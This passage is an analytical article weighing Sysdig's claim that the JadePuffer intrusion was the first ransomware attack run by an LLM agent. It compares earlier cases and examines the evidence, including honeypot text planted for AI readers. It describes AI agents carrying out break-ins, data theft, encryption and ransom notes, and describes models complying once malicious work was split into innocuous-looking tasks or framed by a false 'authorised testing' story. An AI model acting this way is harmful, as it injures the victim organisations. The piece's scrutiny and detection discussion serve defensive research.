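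If Clark is right, the email address also suggests that the model did not invent the contact details in the first attack, since an operator who builds an address into a new program presumably reads the mail sent there. The Bitcoin address remains unexplained, because the ENCFORGE note contains no payment address and victims have to write for instructions.

Sysdig also inferred a wider campaign. The command that started the encryption was labelled "gcp_h1", which Clark took as a sign that the operator was tracking this machine as one of several targets on Google Cloud. The Hacker News (2026), a cybersecurity news site, pointed out that Sysdig had disclosed only one session and had not named a victim or disclosed any other deployment. The site asked Sysdig about the scope of the campaign and how confident the company was in the attribution, but had received no answer when it published.

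### How much Sysdig credited to an agent

The ENCFORGE report contains less evidence of an AI agent than its predecessor. Clark relies mainly on the attacker's response to the failed download, which was to build another route. He calls this change of plan "an agentic tell". He counts six scripts in five minutes and 24 seconds, each correcting a fault in the one before, but the accompanying timeline lists seven versions over five minutes and 27 seconds.

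The gaps between versions range from 22 seconds to nearly two and a half minutes. A person typing unaided could hardly have kept up that pace. Someone pasting error messages into a chatbot might have managed the longer gaps but would have struggled with the shorter ones. Clark reports no new test with planted text; the test in the first case had provided a different kind of evidence.

Clark also treats ENCFORGE's help text as an example of attackers' AI agents documenting their own work. Programs written by people have help texts too, so this adds little evidence of AI authorship.

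ENCFORGE is a conventional program that follows fixed steps, not an agent, and it has no networking code to consult a model online. In June the agent had improvised the encryption with the victim's own database software. In July, according to Sysdig, an agent put the program in place, and the program then took over. Clark doesn't discuss whether the operator wrote ENCFORGE, bought it or had a model write it, but describes the change as "consistent with an operator investing in reusable infrastructure". That description gives the human operator a larger role than anything in the 1 July report.

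In the conclusion of the ENCFORGE report, Clark acknowledges the human role in passing, writing that the earlier attack had made it clear that "a human can point an agent at an environment", wording close to that of the CyberScoop interview. Elsewhere the report is still ambiguous about who is acting. In the account of the failed download, the actor is "JADEPUFFER", then "the operator", then "the ATA", all within a few lines.

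### Coverage of ENCFORGE

Infosecurity Magazine covered the new report the same day. Mascellino (2026), in *JadePuffer Returns With Ransomware Designed to Wipe AI Models*, called JadePuffer "the agentic operator documented as the first ransomware campaign run end-to-end" by an LLM. The word "documented" links to Muncaster's article of 6 July, whose headline had said "claim". Over two weeks, the magazine's wording became more certain, although no other company confirmed Sysdig's account. Mascellino doesn't mention the human's role in the first attack and quotes nobody outside Sysdig.

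The article also goes beyond Sysdig's findings. Its headline describes ENCFORGE as wiping models, but the program encrypts them. The article also reports that ENCFORGE "swept every model variant on shared storage in one pass". Clark wrote this about production systems in general, as a warning of what one run could do. He did not say that the attacked machine held any models, and if it was a decoy, it may have held none of value.

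The Hacker News was more careful on this point. It concluded that the evidence showed a live attempt at encryption but not how many model or dataset files the program had successfully encrypted, because Sysdig did not publish the count made by the attacker's last script. But like Mascellino, it repeated the figures of six scripts and five minutes and 24 seconds without noticing that the timeline disagreed with them. It also called JadePuffer an "AI-agent-driven operator", which reverses Sysdig's definition by having the agent drive the operator.

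### The Microsoft podcast

Clark and Crystal Morin discussed the June attack on The Microsoft Threat Intelligence Podcast on 26 August. The show notes call it "one of the first documented cases" of an LLM running a ransomware attack from end to end, whereas Sysdig had written "the first". According to the notes, the episode also covers how the researchers identified the agent "and the direction of a threat actor".

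The notes mention "end-to-end" and a human director in the same short description, which Sysdig's 1 July report had not done. But the wording is Microsoft's, and it doesn't show that Sysdig had withdrawn its claim that the case was a first. The notes also don't identify an earlier case that would explain the change to "one of".

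## Whether it was the first

Microsoft's show notes don't specify which earlier case could rival JadePuffer, but several are candidates. Between August 2025 and early 2026, companies described ransomware that used an AI model while it ran, extortion and espionage carried out largely through Anthropic's Claude models, and a ransomware attack that included AI-written malware. Two of these were also announced as firsts.

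### PromptLock and the New York University prototype

The Slovak security company ESET (2025) announced PromptLock on 27 August 2025 as the first AI-powered ransomware. Its researchers had found samples of it on VirusTotal, a website where people upload suspicious files for scanning. At the time, ESET already considered the program a proof of concept.

PromptLock turned out to be university research. According to NYU Tandon's *AI-Powered Ransomware That Sparked Concern Was NYU's Work*, ESET learned two days later that doctoral candidate Md Raz and colleagues at New York University had built it as a prototype. In an update of 3 September, ESET wrote more guardedly that the prototype "closely resembles" the samples, but maintained that they were "the first known case of AI-powered ransomware". That can be true, because ransomware doesn't have to be used in an attack to count as a known case.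 Infosecurity Magazine also updated its story, which Muncaster's JadePuffer article linked to, to identify PromptLock as the university's prototype.

*Ransomware 3.0* (Raz, Udeshi and colleagues, 2025) describes a small program that contains plain-English instructions instead of the malicious code found in ordinary ransomware. Once someone has installed it, the program sends the instructions to an LLM one task at a time, and the model writes code for each one. The program runs the code and sends the result back to the model. If the code failed, the model suggests a correction and writes the code again.

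The attack has four stages. The program first surveys the machine and lists its files, and the model picks out those that look sensitive. The model then decides whether to steal, encrypt or destroy them and writes the code to do it. Finally, it writes a ransom note that refers to the victim's files. The model receives only one task at a time, phrased as a legitimate request, so it usually complies.

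Sysdig says JadePuffer wrote, tested and corrected code in a similar loop, but the NYU researchers fixed the order of their prototype's stages in advance, so the model could not add a step such as moving to another machine. The prototype also started on a machine the attacker had already compromised, and it could not spread or gain higher privileges.

The team tested it on a Windows PC, a company server and a small computer standing in for an industrial controller. They prepared ten sets of ten sensitive files for each machine and used two of OpenAI's open-weight models as the attacker. Averaged over both models, the code for stealing files worked in 65% of runs, the code for encrypting them in 85% and the code for destroying them in 95%. The smaller model found 63% of the sensitive files and the larger one 69%. The larger model often refused to open personal files, and on the company server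 it extracted their contents in only one of ten runs. In a run that the researchers examined closely, the program encrypted the files despite such a refusal.

A complete run used about 23,000 tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. Raz and colleagues estimate that this would cost about $0.70 at OpenAI's GPT-5 rates, and note that small open-weight models could reduce the cost to zero. The estimate covers the model's work on one machine, but not the break-in or the collection of payment, so it is a poor guide to what JadePuffer's operator spent on more than 600 payloads.

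The researchers never used the prototype outside the laboratory. They too claimed a first, for demonstrating a ransomware attack that an LLM directs throughout. They described a campaign "without human involvement" but said elsewhere that "the adversary initiates" it. Sysdig similarly called its case fully automated although a person had set it up.

### Anthropic's extortion and espionage cases

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025), also from August, describes a campaign with real victims. Someone had used Claude Code, Anthropic's AI agent for programming, to steal data and extort the data's owners. The campaign potentially affected at least 17 organisations in a month, including healthcare providers, emergency services and government bodies.

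Claude scanned thousands of remote-access systems for weaknesses, collected passwords, disguised malicious programs as Microsoft tools and copied data. It analysed the victims' finances to work out how much to demand, and wrote ransom notes asking for $75,000 to $500,000 in Bitcoin. The attacker had given Claude a file of preferred methods that included a cover story about authorised security testing. The attacker threatened to publish the data but did not encrypt it.

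Anthropic's accounts of how much Claude did on its own differ in emphasis. According to OODA Loop, Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, told The Verge that Claude was "executing the operation end-to-end". Three months later, Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) described humans in the operation Klein had discussed as "very much in the loop directing operations". The statements are compatible if Klein meant only the execution of the attack. His wording closely resembled Sysdig's a year later, and in both cases the human role became clearer only afterwards.

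The August report also describes a UK-based seller who used Claude to build ransomware and had offered it on criminal forums since January 2025, for $400 to $1,200 a package. Anthropic judged that the seller could not have written the encryption without help. This ransomware is older than PromptLock, but once finished it was ordinary software, and Anthropic describes no attack that used it.

The November case was espionage, with no ransom demand. Anthropic detected it in mid-September 2025 and attributed it to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group used Claude Code against about 30 organisations, and Anthropic confirmed a handful of break-ins. Claude looked for weaknesses, wrote code to exploit them, tested stolen passwords and sorted the stolen data by intelligence value. People chose the targets and had to approve the move from looking for weaknesses to exploiting them, the use of stolen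 passwords to go further into a network, and the final selection of data to take. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work, and believed this was the "first documented case" of a large-scale cyberattack carried out mostly without human intervention.

The experts quoted in Live Science's *Experts divided over claim that Chinese hackers launched world-first AI-powered cyber attack* disagreed about that estimate. Katerina Mitrokotsa, a cybersecurity professor at the University of St. Gallen, called the operation "a hybrid model" and thought existing tools and scripts could achieve similar efficiencies. She pointed out that Claude had made errors, such as inventing credentials, which people had to correct. Anthropic had reported these errors itself and considered them an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. Seun Ajao of Manchester Metropolitan University found many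 of the details plausible but thought the account was probably overstated. Mike Wilkes, who teaches at Columbia and New York University, thought people who dismissed the attacks as basic were missing the point. He agreed that the techniques were trivial but was alarmed that the AI largely coordinated them itself.

The disagreement is partly about whether to measure the human share of the work by time or by important decisions. Anthropic gives two examples of how the group divided the work. In one, Claude spent 1 to 4 hours finding and exploiting a weakness, and a person spent 2 to 10 minutes on review and approval. In the other, Claude spent 2 to 6 hours extracting a database, and the person spent 5 to 20 minutes. The human share of the time was about 14% at most. But people also made the decisions each operation depended on, so their share would be much larger if measured by important decisions.

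Nobody can make either calculation for JadePuffer. Anthropic could see how attackers used Claude, but Sysdig saw only the traffic at one of the attacked machines.

### Slopoly

IBM's *A Slopoly start to AI-enhanced ransomware attacks* describes an attack in early 2026 in which AI played a much smaller part. A criminal group that IBM calls Hive0163 got into a network by tricking someone into running a malicious command. The group installed two of its usual backdoors, programs that let an attacker send commands to a machine, and later added a new one, which IBM named Slopoly. IBM concluded that an LLM had probably written Slopoly, partly because of its extensive comments and clear variable names. A comment also called the program "polymorphic", which means able to change its own code, but Slopoly could not do this. IBM judged Slopoly "mediocre at best", but the program kept the group connected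 to a server for more than a week.

People ran this attack, and the ransomware was Interlock, a conventional program associated with the group. A real ransomware attack had used AI-written malware months before JadePuffer, with no sign that a model chose any of the steps. The case also shows that a model may have written heavily commented code even when people carry out the attack.

IBM regarded AI-written malware as the first stage of an arms race, and agentic AI and malware that consults a model as the second. IBM said the second stage had so far appeared only in isolated cases, some of them proofs of concept such as PromptLock. Another case of AI assistance came to light in June, when an attacker whom the security company Sophos linked to ransomware was found to have used AI to build a system for testing whether malware could evade detection, according to Help Net Security's *Sophos uncovers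 AI-powered malware lab built for EDR evasion* (2026).

### Which definitions make JadePuffer the first

The table lists the cases by date.

| Case | Date | What the AI did | What people did | Real victim? | Data encrypted for ransom? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ransomware built with Claude | On sale from January 2025 | Wrote essential parts of the program | Directed its development and sold it | None described | No attack described |
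| Extortion using Claude Code | Mid-2025 | Much of the break-ins, theft and analysis; ransom notes | Supplied instructions and directed the operation | Yes, potentially 17 or more | No; threat to publish |
| PromptLock / NYU prototype | August 2025 | Wrote the attack code during each run, chose files and wrote the note | Built and started the program, with its stages in a fixed order | No | Only in tests |
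| Espionage using Claude Code | September 2025 | 80–90% of tactical work, by Anthropic's estimate | Chose targets and approved important steps | Yes, a handful | No |
| Slopoly | Early 2026 | Probably wrote one backdoor | Ran the attack | Yes | Conventional ransomware deployed |
| JadePuffer | June 2026 | Carried out the technical steps, if Sysdig is right | Chose the victim, supplied servers and probably the database password | Yes, according to Sysdig | Yes; other data deleted |

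Whether JadePuffer came first depends on which of these features a definition requires.

| First case of… | Earliest in this comparison | Is it JadePuffer? |
|---|---|---|
| Ransomware written with AI | The program on sale from January 2025 | No |
| Ransomware that consults a model while running | The NYU prototype | No |
| Extortion of real victims with an AI agent doing much of the technical work | The Claude Code extortion campaign | No |
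| A real ransomware attack that included AI-written malware | Slopoly | No |
| A real attack in which an agent carried out the technical steps, including encryption and a ransom demand | JadePuffer | Yes |
| The same, with the attacker able to restore the data on payment | None clearly established | Doubtful |
| Extortion with no human role at all | None | No |

Sysdig's definition doesn't settle whether JadePuffer was first, because Clark requires an end-to-end extortion operation but doesn't mention encryption. Under that definition, the 2025 Claude Code campaign is a serious candidate too, since it involved extortion and had real victims, and Klein had called Claude's part end-to-end.

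Encryption distinguishes JadePuffer from the Claude Code campaign more clearly than human direction does. The attacker in the Claude Code campaign only stole data, while JadePuffer's agent also made the victim's records unreadable, as ransomware traditionally does. People directed the Claude Code campaign, but Anthropic had a reason to stress their role in November, because it was presenting its newer case as a first. It is also unknown how closely JadePuffer's operator followed the attack.

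### Ransomware or wiper

Because of that distinction, it matters whether JadePuffer's attack was really ransomware. Malware that destroys data with no means of recovery is called a wiper, and some wipers pose as ransomware. The best-known example, NotPetya, demanded payment in 2017 but gave victims no working way to get their files back. Raz and colleagues still include it in their history of ransomware, so the boundary is not strict.

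WatchGuard lists JadePuffer as both ransomware and a wiper. It acknowledges that most of what is known comes from Sysdig, so its classification is another interpretation of the same evidence.

"Wiper" is a good description of what happened to the deleted databases, since no decryption key could restore them and there is no evidence that the attacker kept a copy. It is less certain that the 1,342 encrypted Nacos records are lost. Clark considers them unrecoverable because the agent only printed the key. But an agent has to read its code's output to correct errors, and if this output reached the agent too, the key may survive in the operator's logs. Clark doesn't discuss that possibility. Even then, the victim would have to rely on the operator to keep the logs and find the key. TechRadar's warning that "paying up means nothing" was therefore reasonable in practice, although it was more certain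 than the evidence for these records supports.

The attack otherwise looked like ransomware, with a note, a payment address and a contact. Sysdig never saw the agent's instructions, and a botched extortion attempt could have left the same traces as sabotage, so the company could not tell whether the operator wanted money or destruction.

Other evidence makes incompetence more likely. In the NYU tests, the smaller model's encryption code ran successfully eight times but followed the cipher's specification only once. Most of the errors would have been easy to allow for when decrypting, but Raz and colleagues warn that in rare cases such errors could make files unrecoverable. The security company ZeroFox also thinks that code written by autonomous agents is unreliable and likely to lead to "operationally broken extortion demands".

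ENCFORGE, the program Sysdig attributed to the same operator in July, also suggests that the operator was not interested only in destruction, because its design allows for recovery after payment. The Stack, like Mascellino, nevertheless described it as wiping AI models.

Sysdig's claim therefore depends on defining ransomware as an attack that includes encryption and a ransom demand, whether or not the attacker can restore the data. That definition is reasonable, but Clark did not spell it out. The earlier Claude Code campaign would count if a ransom demand alone were enough. If the attacker must be able to restore the data, the June attack may not qualify. The ENCFORGE attack would then be the better candidate, but a conventional program did the encrypting there, probably on Sysdig's own decoy.

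### First documented and first to occur

JadePuffer was a first only in a narrow sense. It is the first publicly documented case in which an LLM agent carried out the technical steps of an attack on a real organisation, including encryption and a ransom demand, after a person had chosen the victim and probably supplied the database password. Even this claim depends on Sysdig's account of the agent and the victim. Callahan, on the news site Forkast, came close to this narrower claim. He credited the agent only with "the execution phase" and mentioned the earlier theft of the credentials, but still called the case "the first instance of agentic ransomware".

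Nobody can show that it was the first such attack. Sysdig learned of it because the agent passed through a server the company was monitoring. Victims of any earlier attack may not have had comparable records, or may have kept them private.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) shows how long disclosure can take. Published in September, it covers operations that Anthropic had disrupted since December 2025. In one, a French-speaking hacktivist used AI agents against European political organisations in spring 2026 and got into at least 14 of 42 targets. Anthropic says this operation ran with minimal human input. In another, suspected affiliates of the extortion group ShinyHunters took login tokens for more than 40 corporate accounts in about 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all the work.

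None of the cyberattacks Anthropic described involved encryption for ransom, so they don't refute Sysdig's claim that JadePuffer was the first agentic ransomware. But at least one of them, the hacktivist's campaign, had begun before June, and Anthropic didn't publish its account until more than two months after Sysdig's announcement. Anthropic also sees only what people do with Claude. If an attacker runs an open-weight model on their own hardware, no AI company has a record of the instructions, and the victim may never find out that an agent was involved.

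## How strong the evidence of autonomy is

When an attacker runs a model on their own hardware, researchers have to rely on the traffic at the machines it attacks. Sysdig did this for JadePuffer, and Clark presents four lines of evidence that an autonomous agent drove the operation. But evidence that a model wrote the code is not enough to show that it acted on its own, because a person can still deliver the code to the target and decide what to ask the model for next.

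Several less autonomous arrangements could have left similar traces. A model might have written the code before the attack began. A person might have pasted the target's responses into a chatbot and sent the code it produced back to the target. Or the attacker might have used an ordinary script with branches for likely errors. The table shows how well each fits what Sysdig reported.

| Evidence | Code a model wrote in advance | A person relaying code from a chatbot | A script with prepared branches |
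|---|---|---|---|
| Comments in the code | Fits most comments, but not those about the victim's databases | Fits | Fits poorly |
| Fast, specific corrections | Fits only if the model foresaw the errors | Fits poorly at the speed Sysdig timed | Fits the simpler corrections |
| Response to planted text | Doesn't fit | Fits | Doesn't fit |
| Bitcoin address from documentation | Fits | Fits | Fits |

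The table leaves out an agent whose operator watches it and approves each step, because everything Sysdig reported fits that arrangement too.

### The comments in the code

The comments are good evidence that a model wrote the code, but weaker evidence of when it wrote it or who sent it to the target. The Slopoly backdoor that IBM analysed had similar comments, but people ran the attack that used it.

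At least part of JadePuffer's code was probably written during the attack, because some of its comments required knowing what the server held. One comment identified a particular database as the largest, and another introduced a list of the victim's databases to delete. But a person could still have obtained this code from a chatbot by pasting in the list of databases and asking which to delete.

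Sysdig had considered this kind of problem more carefully a few weeks earlier. In *AI agent at the wheel*, Clark (2026) described an intrusion of 10 May in which the attacker got in through marimo, a tool for writing and running Python code, and then copied an internal database. Clark assumed the attack was automated and asked whether someone had written the script beforehand or a model was composing it during the session. One clue was a comment in Chinese that meant "See what else we can do". Clark conceded that a person at a keyboard could leave such a comment, but not while sending commands so quickly from six internet addresses. He also listed five formatting habits that suggested a model would be reading the output, such as printing a separator between results. He acknowledged that any one of them could appear in a good human-written script, so his argument relied on finding all five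 together.

Clark makes no such concessions about JadePuffer. For example, he treats the completion marker as an agent's signal that it is ready for the next phase, and as something not typical of a fixed script written by a person. But programmers often have scripts record that a stage has finished.

He also calls the four lines of evidence independent, which is doubtful. If a person had relayed code from a chatbot, the comments, the well-fitted corrections and the Bitcoin address could all have come from the same model. They would tend to appear together whether or not anyone was supervising the model.

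### How fast the attacker corrected errors

Speed is a better test of autonomy, because a person needs time to relay code between a chatbot and the target. The widely quoted 31 seconds covers two payloads, one sent 12 seconds after the failed login and the other 19 seconds later. In each interval, a person would have had to copy the response into the chatbot, wait for an answer, copy the new code and send it. A practised person might manage that once or twice, but would struggle to keep it up.

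The intervals are also rather long for a prepared script, which would normally move to its next branch almost immediately unless its author had built in a delay. They are fairly regular too, since the first login attempt, a simple step, came 12 seconds after the previous payload, and the 15-line correction took 19 seconds. A model writing one payload after another could easily produce that timing.

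Human supervision is much harder to rule out. Many AI coding agents can ask for permission before running a command, and a user can grant it with one keystroke. Clark writes that the correction came "without human intervention", but Sysdig couldn't see the operator's screen.

Sysdig published exact times for only this one sequence from the June attack. Its payloads arrived about 13 or 14 seconds apart on average, and at that pace 600 payloads would have taken a little over two hours. Clark hasn't said how long they actually took. If the operation lasted a day or more, a person would have had many chances to intervene.

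The other corrections are weaker evidence of autonomy because they have no reported times. Turning off the dependency check is a standard fix when MySQL blocks the deletion of linked data. Abandoning a forged token after the server rejects it is about the simplest conditional step a script could have.

Even the reason the account failed is less certain than Clark's conclusion implies. He writes that the password hash would have been blank "if" the software library was unavailable to the program that made it. The final payload changed both the password and the method of hashing it, so its success doesn't prove which had been at fault. The agent may well have identified the cause, because the payload in between made another hash by the original method and could have shown that it was blank. Sysdig could presumably have tested this on the Langflow server, where the code ran, but Clark doesn't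 mention a test.

Sysdig's figures also contain small errors. In the May report, Clark says the attacker first used the cloud credentials four minutes after stealing them, but his timeline puts the first use 48 minutes after the end of the session in which they were stolen. The July report's count of scripts is similarly inconsistent. Neither error affects the 31-second figure, which Clark supports with individual timestamps, but an argument from timing would be stronger if Sysdig had published the full log.

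### The 3AM attack on British schools

In November 2026, researchers at the security company Bitdefender drew a more guarded conclusion from similar evidence. Baciu's *3AM Hits European Schools* describes an attack by an affiliate of the 3AM ransomware operation, meaning a partner who breaks into networks and uses the group's encryption program. The affiliate got into a UK school's network and then reached other schools by setting up trust between their networks, so that accounts from one could log on in another.

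On 13 September, the attacker ran a command and repeated it unchanged 41 seconds later. The attacker changed one part of it 49 seconds after that, and 47 seconds later rewrote the whole command to use an older Windows tool. Baciu would have expected a person to need noticeably longer for the rewrite than for the small change. Across nine retries, the delay ranged from 40 to 101 seconds, whatever the size of the change.

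The attacker took minutes to move on to a new task. Before the retries on 13 September, for example, the attacker had sent simpler commands two to sixteen minutes apart, a pace Baciu compares to that of someone reading the output and thinking about what to do. The pattern suggested that a person chose the tasks and a model handled the retries, and Bitdefender called the attack a hybrid.

There were other signs of an AI model. The attacker tried to reach the schools' backup software through a port and a login method that didn't match the manufacturer's documentation, a mistake Baciu considers typical of writing from memory. The attacker also numbered successive versions of the same script.

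Bitdefender had no access to the attacker's computer. Baciu therefore declines to say which model was involved or whether it ran locally, and acknowledges that a person may have been copying text between the model and the victim's machine.

JadePuffer's timed corrections were much faster than any of the nine retries Bitdefender examined, so copying and pasting is a less plausible explanation for them. But Bitdefender could also compare the retries with the pauses between tasks, and the pauses suggested a person. Sysdig hasn't published enough timing data from the June attack for anyone to make that comparison.

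In the July attack, in which the intruder brought the ENCFORGE program, the first five gaps between script versions lasted from 22 to 63 seconds, according to Clark's figures. The next gap lasted two minutes and 24 seconds, just before the version that went beyond a trial scan and started the real encryption. An operator may have stopped to approve that step, but the attacker may also have been waiting for the trial to finish, so the pause is only a hint of human involvement.

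### The response to planted text

A script can't follow directions written in prose, so the planted text is Sysdig's best evidence that the attack wasn't run by an ordinary script. It is weaker evidence that an agent ran the attack rather than a person, since a person could follow the directions too. Sysdig usually encodes such text, so a person is unlikely to have read it unaided. But a person could have pasted everything the server returned, including the planted text, into a chatbot and followed its suggestions.

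Reworr and Volkov (2024), in *LLM Agent Honeypot*, combined this kind of trap with a timing test on a decoy server to distinguish LLM agents from other attackers. In about three months they recorded more than 8 million hacking attempts and eight potential agents. By June 2026, the project's running tally, Palisade Research's *LLM Agent Honeypot*, had reached 16.6 million interactions. Fourteen visitors had responded to the planted instructions, but Palisade Research counted only the three that also passed the timing test as confirmed agents.

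Sysdig has evidence of both kinds, but Clark doesn't say how quickly the attacker acted on the planted text. A response within seconds would be the strongest evidence in the report. The recurrence weeks apart at least makes an accident unlikely.

Sysdig may have good reason to withhold the text and the action that followed, because publishing a trap would help attackers avoid it. But without those details, outsiders have to trust Sysdig's judgement that the action made sense only if the attacker had understood the text.

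Together, the timing and the planted text make an LLM agent the most likely explanation for the technical work, but they don't show how closely a person was watching the agent.

### The Bitcoin address

The address adds very little to this. Clark includes it in the evidence for his conclusion, but Sysdig couldn't establish where it came from. If the operator supplied it, it isn't evidence of AI. If the model recalled it from training data, that would show that a model wrote part of the ransom note, which the comments in the code already suggest.

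Clark also understates how unlikely it is that the operator's real wallet "happens to coincide" with the example in Bitcoin's documentation. An address of this type encodes a 160-bit number, so there are roughly as many possible addresses as a 1 followed by 48 zeros, and nobody would arrive at the documented one by chance. The operator would have to control that wallet already.

Clark doesn't discuss whether a person might have copied the example as a placeholder and forgotten to replace it. Aaron Walton of Expel thought the operator looked like an amateur, which would fit with such a careless mistake.

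### Whether the Langflow server was a decoy

Sysdig's planted text strongly suggests that the Langflow server was a honeypot, a decoy that security researchers often set up to look like a neglected system and record whatever attackers do to it. This is an inference, because neither of Clark's reports on JadePuffer calls the server a decoy.

Clark writes that a stolen file was saved "inside the jail" and "logged as a captured artifact". A jail is an environment that isolates a program from the rest of a machine. The file store the agent searched accepted the manufacturer's default password and contained a file openly named as credentials, which is what a researcher would put out as bait. Real companies make the same mistakes, but few would leave the server open to the same flaw after an attack like this. Clark reports that the attacker returned after Sysdig published its findings and got in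 the same way.

The server could instead have belonged to a customer who let Sysdig monitor it and plant text on it. It would be odd for a customer to allow that on a machine in real use, especially after the first attack.

A decoy makes some of the evidence better because nobody has a legitimate reason to use it and the researchers know exactly what they put on it. But the agent's success in finding passwords there depended partly on how easy Sysdig had made them to find.

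The harm to a real organisation happened on the database server, which the attacker reached through the Langflow machine. If the Langflow machine was Sysdig's, it must have allowed outgoing connections to someone else's server. People who run decoys usually restrict such connections so that attackers can't use the decoy against others. Clark doesn't say whether Sysdig could have blocked the attack, when its researchers noticed it, or whether they warned the victim. Sysdig's evidence for the destruction is what passed through the Langflow machine, so outsiders have only the company's word that the database server belonged to a real organisation.

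### Whether the encryption key was lost

The agent's code printed the key, so Clark's statement that the agent never transmitted it is true only if the output stayed on the Langflow server. The published payloads suggest that the agent could see this kind of output.

The agent's tests for a way out of the database are the best evidence that it could see what its code printed. The tests only printed their results, so they would have been pointless otherwise. Clark also writes that the contents of the stolen credentials file appeared in full on JadePuffer's terminal. The second version of the ransom note gave the exact number of encrypted records, which the agent presumably learned from an earlier step's output.

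The key therefore probably reached the agent by the same route as everything else. In that case the agent did transmit it, in the ordinary sense of the word, even though none of the code was written to do so. We don't know whether anyone kept the key, because an agent's software may save the whole session or discard older output to make room for new. In the July report's comparison of the two attacks, Clark says only that the key was "never stored".

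Sysdig may also have a copy of the key, because the encryption code ran on the Langflow server and printed it there while Sysdig was recording. If the recording included that output, Sysdig's researchers could have given the victim the key to decrypt the 1,342 configuration records, though not to restore the deleted databases. Clark states that the victim can't recover the records, without mentioning this possibility. Publishing the server's response to that payload, with the key blacked out, would settle most of the matter.

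### Doubts about Sysdig's account

No independent confirmation of the June attack has appeared since The Decoder pointed out that there was none.

Sysdig's commercial interest is visible on the report's page, where Clark's findings appear between an advertisement for the company's detection rules and an invitation to try its cloud security product. In the July report, Sysdig also tells customers that it already maintains rules covering several of the attacker's techniques. This is normal for the industry, and much of what the public knows about cybercrime comes from companies that sell protection against it. Bitdefender also sells such protection, yet its researchers described their case as a hybrid. Sysdig's commercial interest gives no particular reason to think that it invented an attack, but it does give readers reason to look closely at the claims that make the attack sound new, such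 as "first" and "fully automated".

One practitioner went further and wrote in a public post that the whole case felt fake. The practitioner thought the attack code resembled recycled material from hacking contests and published demonstrations, including the variable names, and suspected Sysdig of hype. But the practitioner offered no evidence that Sysdig had made anything up, and admitted to not knowing what to make of the case. One would also expect a model trained on such material to produce recycled code. The practitioner also suggested that someone had used an LLM tool built for hacking contests against a supposedly live target, which is close to what Sysdig described.

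Security specialists had a recent reason to be wary, because a striking figure about AI and ransomware had appeared under a university's name without good evidence. In 2025, researchers at the MIT Sloan School of Management and the security company Safe Security claimed in a working paper that about 80% of ransomware attacks used AI. Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher who follows ransomware groups, publicly ridiculed the paper for describing almost every major group as using AI without giving evidence, and MIT removed it from its website. Sysdig's claim is much easier to examine, since it concerns one attack and comes with code and some timestamps.

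Sysdig doesn't appear to have answered the doubts about JadePuffer directly. The July report repeats the argument for autonomy but adds no outside confirmation. The closest Sysdig came to a reply was in August, when the hosts of The Microsoft Threat Intelligence Podcast asked how the researchers had determined that an LLM was conducting the attack, and Clark explained the planted text.

Outsiders can check some of what Sysdig has published. The July report gives digital fingerprints of the ENCFORGE program, so another company that obtains a copy can confirm it is the same file and test what it does. That would show that the ransomware exists, but not that an agent deployed it. For the June attack, the victim's logs would be the most valuable evidence, because outsiders could use them to confirm the damage and the time of each step without relying on Sysdig.

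### Records that lead back to Sysdig

In a draft analysis open for public comment until 8 August, the Cloud Security Alliance called Sysdig's disclosure corroborated. The analysis cited news reports, which can corroborate a claim if the reporters speak to the victim or examine the evidence themselves. But one of the articles it cited, by Paganini, only retold Sysdig's report.

The OECD entry that the Cloud Security Alliance's draft also cited is weaker evidence still. The OECD's incident monitor labels both its summary of the case and its reasons for the classification as AI-generated. Those reasons begin with what "the article explicitly describes", so the classification rests on a press account. The page also warns readers not to report its contents as the official views of the OECD. The Cloud Security Alliance was therefore supporting Sysdig's report with a machine-written summary of news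 coverage of that same report.

The Cloud Security Alliance's draft also repeats Sysdig's reasoning with less caution. It treats the comments in the code as the operation's distinguishing signature, although a person using a chatbot could produce the same comments. It also says the agent worked without human supervision "at the tactical level". Sysdig saw no sign of supervision in the traffic, but an operator who approved each step would leave no sign there.

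ThaiCERT was more careful, calling the attack "potentially the first documented case" of its kind. Its notice of 6 July, based on BleepingComputer's article, advised organisations to update Langflow and limit access to exposed systems, which made sense whether or not an AI agent had carried out the attack. Readers could reasonably assume from a government body's notice that officials had looked into the case, but the notice describes no investigation by ThaiCERT.

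WatchGuard's *Ransomware Tracker (Entry #356)* relies openly on Sysdig's research but changes some of the facts. It describes ransomware deployed "across the network", but Sysdig reported encryption on a single database server. It also attributes the permanent loss of data to the encryption algorithm, although the algorithm was an ordinary, reversible one.

Coverage of the second attack followed the same course. The Circuit wrote that BleepingComputer had "confirmed" Sysdig's report on ENCFORGE.

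## What practitioners said about speed and defence

Most of the security professionals journalists consulted gave advice similar to ThaiCERT's, and many also warned that attackers using AI agents would leave defenders less time. They were commenting on Sysdig's report and offered no new evidence about the intrusion.

| Speaker | Employer and what it sells | On speed | Main advice |
|---|---|---|---|
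| Heath Renfrow | Fenix24: recovery after breaches | Hours of an attacker's work could shrink to minutes | Patching, access controls, tested recovery |
| Roey Eliyahu | Salt Security: protection for APIs, the interfaces between programs | Defenders have "seconds, not hours" | Find out which systems hold credentials and what those open |
| Sally Vincent | Exabeam: software that searches logs for unusual behaviour | AI speeds up attacks on unpatched systems | Patching |
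| Shane Barney | Keeper Security: management of passwords and privileged accounts | A credential failure at machine speed | Time-limited access, vaults, live monitoring |
| Ram Varadarajan | Acalvio: decoys that expose intruders | Neglected systems are now the most attacked | None quoted |
| Andrew Obadiaru | Cobalt: penetration testing | Destruction can come before detection | Measure response times; test AI applications |
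| Noelle Murata | Xcape: security services | Response that depends on people is "completely obsolete" | Automated monitoring and isolation |
| Mari DeGrazia, Sean O'Connor | SANS: security training | Less time, but the same strategy | Patching, hardening, detection |

Some of the advice matches what the speaker's company sells. Barney told Hackread, as The Decoder reported, that companies should limit privileged access, keep secrets in vaults and monitor sessions as they happen, which is roughly what Keeper sells. But he has also worked outside the industry, spending six years as chief information security officer of US Citizenship and Immigration Services, according to Keeper Security (2025). Renfrow's advice to patch would, if anything, lose Fenix24 customers.

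### Whether defenders have only seconds

Security teams need time to notice an alarm, decide whether it is real and cut off the affected machine. Eliyahu told ITPro that a human attacker whose code fails "waits, reassesses, consults", whereas an agent corrects the code and retries in under a minute. Obstacles that used to slow attackers down would therefore delay an agent less, leaving defenders less time to respond.

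Eliyahu added that the time between the first detection signal and material damage "is now measured in seconds, not hours", but Sysdig's figures don't support this.

| Time | What it covers |
|---|---|
| 31 seconds | From a failed login to the code that corrected the account |
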